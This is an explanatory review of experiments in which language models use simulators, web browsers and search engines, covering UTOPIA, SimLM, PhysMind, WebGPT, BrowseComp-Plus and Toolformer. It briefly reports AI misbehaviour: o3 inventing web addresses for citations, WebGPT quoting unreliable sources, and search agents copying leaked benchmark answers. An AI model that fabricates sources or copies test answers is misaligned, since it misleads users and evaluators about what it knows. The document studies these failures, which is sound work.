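| Model | Zero-shot, alone | Zero-shot, simulator | Few-shot, alone | Few-shot, simulator |
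|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 1.3B | 15.1% | 29.8% | 36.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3 175B | 24.0% | 51.9% | 38.2% | 84.2% |
| InstructGPT 175B | 50.3% | 84.3% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

The simulator more than doubled the accuracy of GPT-3 175B, and InstructGPT made almost no mistakes when it had both the simulator and five examples. The small model with a simulator did better than the large model without one, a result Liu and colleagues stress, but the lead was modest. In the few-shot condition it was 8.5 points, and it disappeared when the large model answered several times and took the most common answer, a method that scored 46.9%. In the zero-shot condition the lead was about six points by the table above, but less than one point by another figure the paper gives for the large model, 29%.

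The large model also gained far more from the simulator. With five examples, GPT-3 175B gained 46 points and GPT-3 1.3B gained 10, although both had the same kind of hint. Using even a one-line result evidently takes some skill. Liu and colleagues show an error in which the model answered that block Y would be faster after a collision, although the hint stated that block X had the greater velocity. They found such errors mostly in small models.

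The model fails for a different reason in another of their examples, where two objects fall from different heights and the question asks which will land first. The hint gave only their acceleration, which is the same for both and doesn't settle the question, since the object that starts lower lands first. Liu and colleagues count the model's confused reply as a failure of reasoning, but the software was at least partly at fault because it reported the wrong quantity.

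### When the hint is wrong

To find out what the gain depended on, Liu and colleagues altered the hints given to GPT-3 175B. A mismatched hint described a different quantity from the one in the question, such as acceleration instead of velocity. An incorrect hint reversed the simulation's result, for example by replacing "greater" with "smaller".

| Hint | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.9% | 84.2% |
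| Correct, without the word "Hints:" | 51.0% | 83.0% |
| Mismatched | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.6% | 39.6% |
| None | 24.0% | 38.2% |

The content of the hint clearly matters, but the wording around it makes little difference. Mismatched hints still helped, perhaps because comparing related quantities often gives the same answer. For instance, if two sleds start from rest, the one with the greater acceleration also has the greater velocity later.

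In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 scored about the same on average with incorrect hints as with no hints. This does not support their warning that a poor simulator will lead to worse results than no simulator at all.

One reason may be that GPT-3 had little accuracy to lose. The paper gives no chance level, but the usual answers are X, Y or "the same", so random guessing among them would score about 33%. GPT-3 alone scored 38.2% with five examples and 24.0% with none. A false hint can do much more damage to a model that would otherwise have been right, so InstructGPT, which scored 68.6%, would have been a better test.

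Even so, the score with incorrect hints is surprisingly high. Suppose GPT-3 follows a share f of the hints and otherwise answers as well as it does alone. Its few-shot score with correct hints then gives:

0.842 = f + (1 − f) × 0.382

So f is about 74%. If the model followed false hints equally often, it would be right only when it ignored the hint and answered correctly by itself, about 10% of the time (0.26 × 0.382). The observed score was 39.6%. A likely explanation is that some of the "incorrect" hints were still correct, because swapping "greater" and "smaller" doesn't change a hint that two quantities are the same. If a third of the hints were like this, the expected score would rise to about 35%. The worked examples may also have contained false hints next to correct answers, which would teach the model to distrust hints. Liu and colleagues do not describe either detail, so the experiment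 is weak evidence that false simulations are harmless. Researchers have since tested the effect of false results from search and code tools more directly.

### What made the task easy

The experiment favoured the simulator partly because MuJoCo produced both the hints and the answer key. If the converter set up a scene correctly, the hint would agree with the key even if MuJoCo's physics was wrong. UTOPIA therefore cannot measure how well the simulator matches the real world. This is a small concern for textbook mechanics, since physics engines handle falling balls well. It would matter more for cloth, fluids or objects that break.

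Second, the converter was trained on the same kinds of question it was tested on. Liu and colleagues wrote scene templates for every sub-task in UTOPIA and used them to generate 200,000 pairs of questions and scene files for training. InstructGPT's score of 99.1% suggests that the converter rarely made a mistake, because frequent bad hints would have lowered the score. But the result is little evidence of how the converter would handle a question from outside the templates.

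The converter's training also affects a comparison that Liu and colleagues use to show that their method generalises. They fine-tuned PaLM 62B, a Google model, on one scene at a time and tested it on the others. After training on motion, it scored 70% on motion but only 24% on projectiles. PaLM with a simulator and without fine-tuning scored between 75% and 85% on all six scenes, but the converter had trained on all of them.

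Third, the hint nearly gives away the answer. In the baseball example, the model only has to repeat that the times are the same. Outside UTOPIA, a simulator usually returns positions and velocities at thousands of moments, and the relevant values have to be picked out.

Using the values 10 and 1 works because UTOPIA's questions have the same answer for any pair of values in the right order. But if a question asked whether a heavy, slow cart or a light, fast one has more momentum, the answer would depend on how much heavier one cart is and how much faster the other is. One simulation with arbitrary numbers could then be misleading.

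### How commentators read it

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2022) that he saw Mind's Eye as a sign that existing models could do more than people knew, which he called a "capability overhang". He pointed out that the technique was generic, since it only requires passing data to an outside program and reading the output. He expected this to make models much more useful and much more dangerous, without any new AI technology. The Decoder, a technology news site, stayed closer to the paper and presented the simulator as a remedy for models that learn about the world only from text.

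Clark was right that the approach was generic. Models now use search engines, code interpreters and databases in much the same way, often through a shared protocol. But passing data to the tools and reading their results has turned out to be a large part of the difficulty, especially with simulators.

### Aiming a ball with SimLM

In UTOPIA, the model reads a description of a situation and predicts what happens. Engineers often face the inverse problem of finding conditions that produce a desired outcome. *SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) gives language models a simple version of this problem. The model chooses a height h and a horizontal velocity v for a ball so that its third bounce lands within 1 metre of a point 50 metres away.

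On flat ground, the problem has a neat solution. Each bounce in SimLM multiplies the ball's speed by e = 0.9. The first landing is v√(2h/g) metres away. After each bounce the ball moves more slowly and spends less time in the air, so each later hop covers e² times the distance of the one before it. The first landing comes after only half a hop, which is why the later terms have a factor of 2:

x₃ = v√(2h/g) × (1 + 2e² + 2e⁴) ≈ 3.93 × v√(2h/g)

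A ball thrown from a height of 5 metres at 12.6 metres per second solves the task. Memery and colleagues wanted to test physical intuition more than calculation, and treated the ball's bounciness as an unknown. A simulator makes up for the missing value by showing where a trial throw lands. For a given height, the distance is proportional to the throwing speed, so if a first throw reaches 40 metres, throwing 25% faster will reach 50.

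In SimLM, the model proposes values, reads where the ball bounced, criticises its own attempt and tries again, up to five times. The baseline reasons in writing and gives one answer without feedback. Some runs also included examples from the same model's earlier successes. The table shows the average miss in metres on flat and wave-shaped ground, over about 1,000 trials per condition.

| Model and ground | No examples, alone | No examples, simulator | Two examples, alone | Two examples, simulator |
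|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, flat | 34.8 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2, wavy | 32.1 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5, flat | 19.2 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5, wavy | 37.0 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 29.1 |

With two examples, the simulator reduced the error in every case. Without examples, it slightly increased GPT-3.5's error, even though the model had several chances to correct itself. On flat ground, where one result is enough to work out the right speed, the best average miss was still 15 metres. The simulator gave the models the information they needed, but they often failed to use it. Chan and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models on PhysMent, their benchmark of simulated experiments.

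On wavy ground, a ball can bounce backwards, and a small change in the throw can send it somewhere quite different. Examples alone helped little there and often increased the error, but examples combined with feedback from the simulator helped every model.

Memery and colleagues then tried three-dimensional pool. To pot a ball, the model had to choose five numbers that set the speed, direction and spin of the shot. Four models succeeded in 0.5% to 1.4% of trials alone and in 0.8% to 2.0% with the simulator, compared with 0.4% for random shots. These small gains may not come from the feedback, because the models with the simulator could retry up to three times, and a trial counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. At the unaided rates, at least one of three independent attempts would have succeeded in about 1.5% to 4.1% of trials. A model's attempts are not independent, since it tends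 to repeat its mistakes, but there is no sign that it learned much from watching its shots.

### Making the output readable

Pool was difficult partly because a single shot produced a long list of collisions and positions, which the model had to search to find out why the shot missed. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, a later project by two of the same researchers, addresses this by translating the raw record of a simulation, called a trace, into a short list of events such as "ball rolls over obstacle".

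Small programs do the translating, each of which detects one pattern. They fill in a table with a row for every moment and a column for every pattern, where a 1 means the pattern is present at that moment. A person or a language model suggests names for the patterns. Another language model then writes candidate programs, which an evolutionary search tests and improves.

The search scores programs without labelled examples, on the assumption that similar simulations should contain similar events. A program scores well if the simulations it treats as similar also have objects moving along similar paths, and if it detects something that the existing programs miss. Long or slow programs lose points.

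Language models summarised simulations and answered questions about them more effectively with these event lists than with raw traces. The method can also turn a goal stated in ordinary language into a program that scores how well a simulation meets it, and a conventional optimiser then searches for the best action. This avoids the weakness that SimLM exposed, because the language model only has to define success. However, each library of detectors works in only one environment, so detectors developed for pool do not work in another physics game.

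### Building a simulation from video

Models have become better at physics since GPT-3, though unevenly. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a simulator on multiple-choice questions about balance, levers and Newton's first law. The questions came with images from real and simulated experiments. Scores ranged from 25%, about the level of guessing, to 85%, and no model was best in all three areas.

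*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulator could help with video. This is much harder than the task in UTOPIA because the system isn't given a description of the scene in words. It first has to find the objects, reconstruct their shapes and track their positions in three dimensions. It does this with existing vision programs, coordinated by Google's Gemini-3-Flash, a model that accepts video.

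It then looks for physical values that reproduce the observed motion: starting velocities, friction, bounciness and relative masses. A video of a collision can reveal only the ratio of two masses. If two objects approach at speed u, the collision gives each of them an impulse J, in opposite directions:

J = (1 + e)u / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Each object's velocity changes by J divided by its mass. If both masses were ten times larger, J would be ten times larger too, so the objects would move at the same velocities and the video would look the same.

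PhysMind builds this simulated world once per video, before receiving any questions. It explains events by inspecting the record, makes predictions by letting the motion continue, and answers counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without the red ball, by removing the ball and rerunning the simulation.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 4,280 questions from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated videos of simple objects colliding on a table. A question counts as correct only if the model judges every answer option correctly.

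| System | Explanation | Prediction | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2% | 25.4% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 50.3% | 42.7% | 16.6% | 34.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with PhysMind | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% | 67.2% |

The very large gain on counterfactual questions depends on running the simulation. In a smaller test on 100 scenes, PhysMind scored 71.9% on these questions, but only 16.2% when the model could read the objects' reconstructed paths and not run the simulation. On prediction questions, removing the simulation made almost no difference (60.0% with it, 61.4% without). This makes sense because a model can often predict by extending a motion it has already seen, whereas the video doesn't show the collisions that would have happened in a counterfactual case.

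GPT-5.5 alone was much better at prediction than Gemini-3-Flash with PhysMind, so using a stronger model can improve prediction more than adding a simulator. Yang and colleagues did not connect GPT-5.5 to PhysMind. The comparison may understate GPT-5.5's ability, since models that could not accept video received only eight still frames.

Accuracy also depended on how the simulator calculated motion. PhysMind uses exact formulas for motion between collisions. For example, an object sliding at speed v with friction coefficient μ stops after v/(μg) seconds. When Yang and colleagues replaced these formulas with a simulator that advances in small fixed steps, overall accuracy fell from 73.1% to 30.8%. A step-by-step simulator can describe the same physics, but it is harder to fit to a video because each adjustment to the friction or starting speed has to pass through many steps, and small errors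 accumulate.

Yang and colleagues traced each of the 117 errors in the 100 scenes to its earliest visible mistake. In 108 of them (92%), the simulated world was wrong before the model used it to answer the question. For example, the system had merged two objects, mistimed a collision or lost track of an object near the edge of the picture. The other nine errors were put in a mixed category. By contrast, the converter almost always built the right scene with UTOPIA's ready-made templates.

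CLEVRER is still a favourable test for PhysMind, because a physics engine generated its videos and they show rigid objects moving on a flat surface, which PhysMind's formulas describe well. PhysMind can change a simulated world only by removing an object, so it could not simulate what would happen if a ball were heavier. The gain was smaller on Physion++, a second benchmark, in which the model must predict whether two objects will touch. PhysMind scored 59.6%, compared with 51.6% for Gemini-3-Flash alone and 58.1% for GPT-5.5. The questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. With only 384 trials, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

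### Deciding when to simulate

If simulation helps with some questions more than others, a system might do best to use it selectively. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with written reasoning on 580 questions about flowing liquids and bouncing balls. The simulator was a video-generation model, which produces plausible footage from a starting image. Unlike MuJoCo, it does not calculate forces, so its footage can break the laws of physics even when the starting image is right.

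One question asks which container a light blue fluid would reach if someone removed a pink stick. A language model rewrites the question without the "if" clause, and an image model removes the stick from the picture. The video model then generates the flow, and a model that accepts video answers the question from the result. An error at any stage can make the answer wrong.

Simulation nevertheless helped with counterfactual questions. On counterfactual questions about liquids, it scored 10 points higher than written reasoning with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 points higher with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. On questions about the properties of the bouncing balls, such as which is more elastic, written reasoning scored as much as 27 points higher. The original video already contains the evidence for these questions, and generated footage can contradict it.

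When Gemini 3 Pro used more reasoning to interpret the generated simulation videos, its accuracy on counterfactual questions about liquids fell from 54.1% to 43.5%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the extra reasoning may have led the model to discount what the videos showed.

To choose between the methods, Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network, which looks at the question and the first frame of the video. For each training question, they tried both methods five times and recorded how often each was right. The network learned to estimate the simulator's share of the combined success rate:

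y = p_sim / (p_sim + p_reasoning)

A value above 0.5 means that simulation was right more often. The system simulates only if the estimate is above 0.53, because it adds a 0.03 penalty for generating video. With Gemini 3 Pro, it simulated 48% of counterfactual questions and 28% of property questions, without being given each question's category. Its accuracy was close to that of the better method in each category.

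Wang and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro directly whether a question needed a simulator. It almost always answered no, including on the counterfactual questions where simulation improved its answers.

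## Experiments that add a web browser or search engine

A search engine, unlike a physics engine, returns what people have written, so a model that searches has to judge its sources as well as read them. In 2021, OpenAI tried to teach a model this skill by having it learn from people. More recent experiments show that finding the right page is often harder than using it. The benefit of search is also hard to measure because many of the test answers are on the web.

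### WebGPT's text browser

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to research questions online and write short answers with references. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One was why people consider certain words "bad".

The model used a text-only browser. At each step, the software gave it a summary containing the question, its past actions and part of the current page, and the model replied with one command.

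| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and lists the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens a page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up, Top, Back | Move within a page or return to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write the answer or to reject the question |

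The summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model stopped browsing or reached the limit of 100 actions, the software gave it the question and the saved quotations, and it wrote its answer from these.

The software saved a quotation only if the text appeared on the page. The model therefore could not invent a source, although it could still choose a bad one or misread what it found. The software also removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, so that the model could not copy an existing answer.

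### Learning from demonstrations and preferences

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without further training, so contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations by answering questions with a graphical version of the browser. Nakano and colleagues then trained the model to imitate the contractors' commands.

Imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond the people it copied. The researchers therefore also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question and chose the better one. They used most of these to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

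P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the prediction is that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

The best version of WebGPT had 175 billion parameters. It answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring answer. People preferred these picks to single answers from the imitation-only model 68% of the time. The 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model scores them after each has gathered its information. Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but it helped less.

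This training took roughly 5,000 hours of human work, at about 15 minutes per demonstration and about 10 per comparison. The comparisons were also a noisy measure of quality, since two contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time.

### Comparisons with people

With ties counted as half, people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful.

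The comparison between WebGPT and its human demonstrators is more informative than the one with Reddit answers, partly because the demonstrators' answers had references, as WebGPT's did, so judges could check both. Reddit answers seldom cite sources, so the researchers removed WebGPT's references for that comparison, and judges had to check facts themselves or rely on their impressions. Those judges also had only minimal instructions, so it is hard to know what they were rewarding. Differences in style may have revealed which answer came from Reddit. The demonstrators had the same task and browser as the model, whereas Reddit users often want an original explanation in simple terms, and many questions there receive only a few careless replies.

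Even the result against the demonstrators needs careful interpretation. WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question, and a reward model trained on the same kind of judgement chose among them, whereas a demonstrator wrote one answer. The demonstrators were generally well educated but not experts on each question. The 56% therefore shows that the whole system could compete with a paid generalist at this task.

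Neither comparison shows how much the browser helped, because neither includes GPT-3 without it.

### Comparisons with GPT-3 alone

A smaller test on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, better isolates the browser's effect. Nakano and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3 in the same way on 256 questions, but gave one of them WebGPT's answers to read first. That copy scored 69.5%, compared with 58.7% for the other. On questions that shared neither their wording nor their answer with the dataset's training questions, the scores were 52.4% and 39.0%. This test used the imitation-only model, so the gain did not depend on choosing among 64 attempts.

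The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers based on common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, so 21% were true but told the reader little. "I have no comment" counts as true on this test, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution.

WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures at every model size, but this comparison is less controlled than the one on TriviaQA. People graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were graded automatically. A length limit accidentally left about 3% of WebGPT's answers empty, and these counted as true. WebGPT had also been trained on human preferences, so some of its advantage may not come from the browser.

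### Two kinds of false statement

Nakano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false statement by cause. An imitative falsehood is one that the training objective itself encourages. A model trained to predict human text will learn to repeat misconceptions that people often write down. More data and a larger model do not solve this, since a better predictor may reproduce the misconception more faithfully. A non-imitative falsehood occurs when the model fails at its training objective. Most hallucinations, meaning plausible statements with no basis in fact, are non-imitative.

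A browser can reduce imitative falsehoods by changing the sources the model draws on. Bing filters out some poor pages, and the contractors were told to prefer trustworthy sources. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. WebGPT replied that you might cut yourself and annoy other people. The share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3.

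The same mechanism can introduce a falsehood. Another question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. GPT-3 replied that it had no comment, while WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such failures happen. They suspect that WebGPT chose sources badly because TruthfulQA's questions differ from the ELI5 questions it was trained on, and they suggest training on trick questions to fix this.

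The evidence on non-imitative falsehoods is indirect because the researchers did not measure them. Contractors found subtle hallucinations difficult to spot. The researchers believe that browsing helped, since earlier work had found that looking up documents reduces hallucination, and WebGPT was about as accurate as the demonstrators on ELI5. The remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. Readers may find these harder to notice than outright fabrications, because the cited page is real and on the right topic.

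### What references do for reliability

References make an answer much easier to check. Contractors judged whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. They did not have to establish whether it was true, which could require expert knowledge. This is faster and more consistent, and users can follow the same references later.

But a supported claim can still be false. Training on these judgements rewards a model for finding sources that contractors will find convincing, even if the sources give a one-sided picture. A judge who sees only the selected quotations cannot tell what the model left out. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions behind a question. In a test with 60 questions, it tended to be less accurate when the question assumed a false belief, as in "Why did the government fake the moon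 landing?" The test was too small to be conclusive, and the models generally rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them.

A model can also select one-sided evidence when the question contains no false belief. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. Even an answer with sound references could have misled a reader about weddings in general. As one remedy, they propose training models to search for evidence on both sides of a claim.

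Citations may also lead readers to trust an answer too much. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which is called automation bias, and Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's authoritative appearance could make this worse. The effect could cancel out a gain in accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a model without references gives false answers 40% of the time and readers believe half of them, while a model with references gives false answers 25% of the time and readers believe 90% of them. The first model would leave readers with a false belief 20% of the time, and the second 22.5% of the time. The warning is not a measurement of how readers behave, but it does mean that accuracy alone cannot show whether references make people better informed.

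### Finding pages that are hard to find

Search agents now attempt much harder questions. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to verify but very hard to find. Typically, a question describes a person or thing through several clues, and no single obvious search brings up a page that satisfies all of them.

On the live web, a wrong answer may come from the model or the search engine, and the results change from day to day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. It kept 830 of the questions, for which people had verified documents that supported every clue, and added many related documents that could mislead an agent. It then tested the same models with two search engines. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B represents texts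 as lists of numbers and can match a query to a document with a similar meaning but different words.

| Model | Accuracy, word matching | Accuracy, meaning matching | Searches per question | Cited documents that were verified evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 | 83.4% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 58.5% |
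| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 20.0% |

The last two columns show results with the search engine that matches meaning. These models date from 2025, and newer ones are stronger, but the comparison between search engines is still informative. Switching to the one that matches meaning more than doubled the accuracy of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, with no change to the models. A published score for a "search agent" therefore depends partly on its search engine.

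To see how much of the difficulty lay in searching, Chen and colleagues gave the models all the verified documents for each question. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 93.5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 10.4% to 83.3%. In SimLM, by contrast, the simulator supplied the needed information and the models often failed to use it. The gains from the verified documents somewhat exaggerate the role of searching, however, because a model that receives only good documents does not have to recognise them among misleading ones.

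Good agents find much more evidence by rewording their searches. When Chen and colleagues entered each full question as a single query in a word-matching search engine, the first 100 results contained only 4.7% of the verified evidence. GPT-5 used the same engine but wrote its own queries, about 23 per question with five results each, and found 61.7% of the evidence in a similar number of results.

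The agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question.

Each agent also had to state how confident it was in its answer. GPT-4.1's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 55 points even with the better search engine, compared with 9 points for GPT-5. So GPT-5's stated confidence was a reasonable guide to which answers needed checking, while a user would have learned little from GPT-4.1's. The better search engine reduced calibration error for most models but raised o3's from 13 to 17 points.

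### Whether citations support the answer

The table's last column gives a rough measure of citation quality. Of the documents that o3 cited, 92% were among those that people had verified as evidence. For Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, the figure was just under 60%. Citation quality also depended on the search engine. GPT-5's figure fell from 83% to 72% when the search engine relied on word matching.

This measure works at the level of documents, so a citation counts as good if the document supports some part of the question, even if it doesn't support the sentence the agent attached it to. The measure can also be too harsh, because a useful document that nobody had verified counts as a bad citation. The agents also cited only some of the evidence. GPT-5 cited 62% of the verified documents, so a reader who followed every reference might still be unable to confirm the whole answer.

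To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave o3 the questions and their correct answers, and instructed it to find a web page that supported each clue. It returned usable evidence for 1,142 of the 1,266 questions. They dropped 137 of these because they could not retrieve at least one of the pages, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. People then read the pages for the remaining 1,005 questions and marked the passages that supported each clue. Only 830 questions passed, even though the checkers could correct the clues and look for better pages themselves.

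Some of these losses involved genuine pages that were hard to download for technical reasons, and the researchers excluded some questions for other reasons, so the losses do not measure how often citations were false. They do show that a model can answer correctly and still give references that do not establish the answer. WebGPT's software had prevented one of these errors, citing an invented page, by accepting only quotations from pages the model had opened.

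### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

A model's score with tools combines what it knew with what it looked up or calculated. The simplest way to measure what the tools add is to test the same model with and without them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, has become a common test for this.

A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's results, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger gain for Grok 4, from 25.4% without web access to 38.6% with it. But each gain equals about 18% of the questions that the model got wrong without tools. A stronger model has fewer mistakes for a tool to correct, so comparing gains in percentage points can make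 tools look less useful than they are.

Even a pair of scores leaves several things unknown. Let a be the model's accuracy without tools, g the share of its wrong answers that tools correct, and h the share of its right answers that tools spoil. Its accuracy with tools is then:

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

Mythos Preview's scores are consistent with tools that corrected 18% of its mistakes and never made a right answer wrong, but also with tools that corrected 25% of its mistakes and made 5% of its right answers wrong. The tools' reliability differs between these two cases, and only the results for each question can be used to tell which is correct.

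The pair also does not show which tool was responsible for the gain. Mythos Preview could search and read the web, but it could also run code and work through up to three million tokens with periodic summaries. Some of the gain may have come from calculation or from being able to work through more tokens.

Some of it could also have come from finding the test answers online. Anthropic tried to prevent this by blocking websites known to discuss HLE. Another Claude model then reviewed every transcript, and any answer that had come from such a source counted as wrong. This rule is strict, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it works only if the reviewer notices the source.

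### When the answers are on the web

Wang and colleagues studied how often this happens. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent whose every step they could inspect, on six sets of medical questions. In one case the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning to adopt it.

Wang and colleagues separated three kinds of leak. A search may return links to a site that hosts the benchmark or exam questions, a page with the question's wording or source article but not the answer, or a page with both the question and its answer. The last column of the table shows how many questions had the third kind of leak, calculated from their counts.

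| Questions | Search off | Search on | Question and answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE, 149 medical and related questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |

On MedQA, MMLU and Medbullets, finding leaked answers could account for the entire gain from search, because the share of leaked questions is at least as large as the improvement. On MedXpertQA, it could account for only about one point of the 12-point gain. On HLE, the agent answered 14 more questions correctly with search than without it, but had found the answer to only three. MedMCQA is in between, since the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions but still scored about 85% on the others.

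Wang and colleagues estimate that the HLE score is inflated by up to four points, based on the difference between the overall score of 24.8% and the score of 20.8% on questions where no benchmark-related links appeared. This assumes that questions with and without such links are equally difficult, which may not be true. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where the links appeared, so seeing one evidently doesn't always help. The number of answers found is a better guide, but it is probably somewhat low, because the automatic detector missed about one in six of the leaks that people identified on Medbullets.

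Commercial agents also find benchmark answers online. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added little, and a high rate of leakage does not imply a large inflation of the score. The score without search may itself be inflated, since MedQA dates from 2021 and the model could have seen its questions in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents actually search or only verify what they already know, and on MedQA Gemini could mostly have been verifying.

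Whether finding a leaked answer is a fault also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search selected sources, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical research articles, its leakage rate was 78%. This makes the score nearly meaningless as a test of reasoning, but a doctor who asked the same question would want the agent to find the article. The result would be good evidence that the agent can look up published findings, but not that it can work out something nobody has published.

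Developers can limit the problem by blocking known sources, as Nakano and colleagues did, or by using a fixed collection of documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus. A blocklist misses copies on unfamiliar sites, and a fixed collection is less realistic than the web. Wang and colleagues also recommend private or newly generated questions, and they urge companies to publish their agents' searches and the pages the agents opened. Outsiders could then use those records to remove the questions whose answers the agent had found and rescore the test.

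## Training experiments in which tool use emerges

WebGPT learned to browse from thousands of human demonstrations. Later experiments use far fewer demonstrations or none, and researchers often say that tool use "emerges" in them. The word can mean three things, and a result may support one without supporting the others. Tool use emerges with scale if large models benefit from a tool that small models trained in the same way cannot use. It emerges under reward if a model learns to use a tool because doing so leads to right answers, not by copying examples. Finally, an agent can discover a tool by finding a use for an object that nobody provided for that purpose.

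### Emergence with scale: Toolformer

*Toolformer* is the main evidence that tool use emerges with scale. Researchers at Meta started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. People wrote a handful of examples for each tool, and the model produced the rest of its training data in four steps.

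1. Sampling. A prompt with the examples asks the model to insert tool calls into ordinary web text. The software finds the positions where the model is most likely to start a call and samples several candidate calls at each.
2. Executing. The software runs every candidate call and records the result.
3. Filtering. It keeps a call only if the result makes the following text easier to predict.
4. Fine-tuning. The model trains on the same web text with the surviving calls and their results inserted.

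The filter uses the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model finds the actual text unlikely. For a call at position i, with some extra text z placed in front of the passage, the loss is:

Lᵢ(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ log P(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens from position i onwards. The weights w add up to 1 and shrink to zero after five tokens, so a result counts only if it helps immediately. Let L⁺ be the loss when z contains the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is smaller. The software keeps the call if:

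L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.

One of the web texts gives the approximate length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, the model inserted the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?", and the question-answering tool returned "6,853 km". This call's real score was 2.08. To illustrate with invented losses, suppose the loss on the next five tokens is 3.10 without a call, 3.00 with the question alone and 0.92 with the question and answer. Then L⁻ is 3.00, and subtracting 0.92 gives 2.08. With natural logarithms, this score means that the answer made each of those tokens about eight times as likely (e²·⁰⁸ ≈ 8), on a weighted average. L⁻ includes the unanswered question because a question alone can make the next tokens easier to predict, and the score should count only what the tool added.

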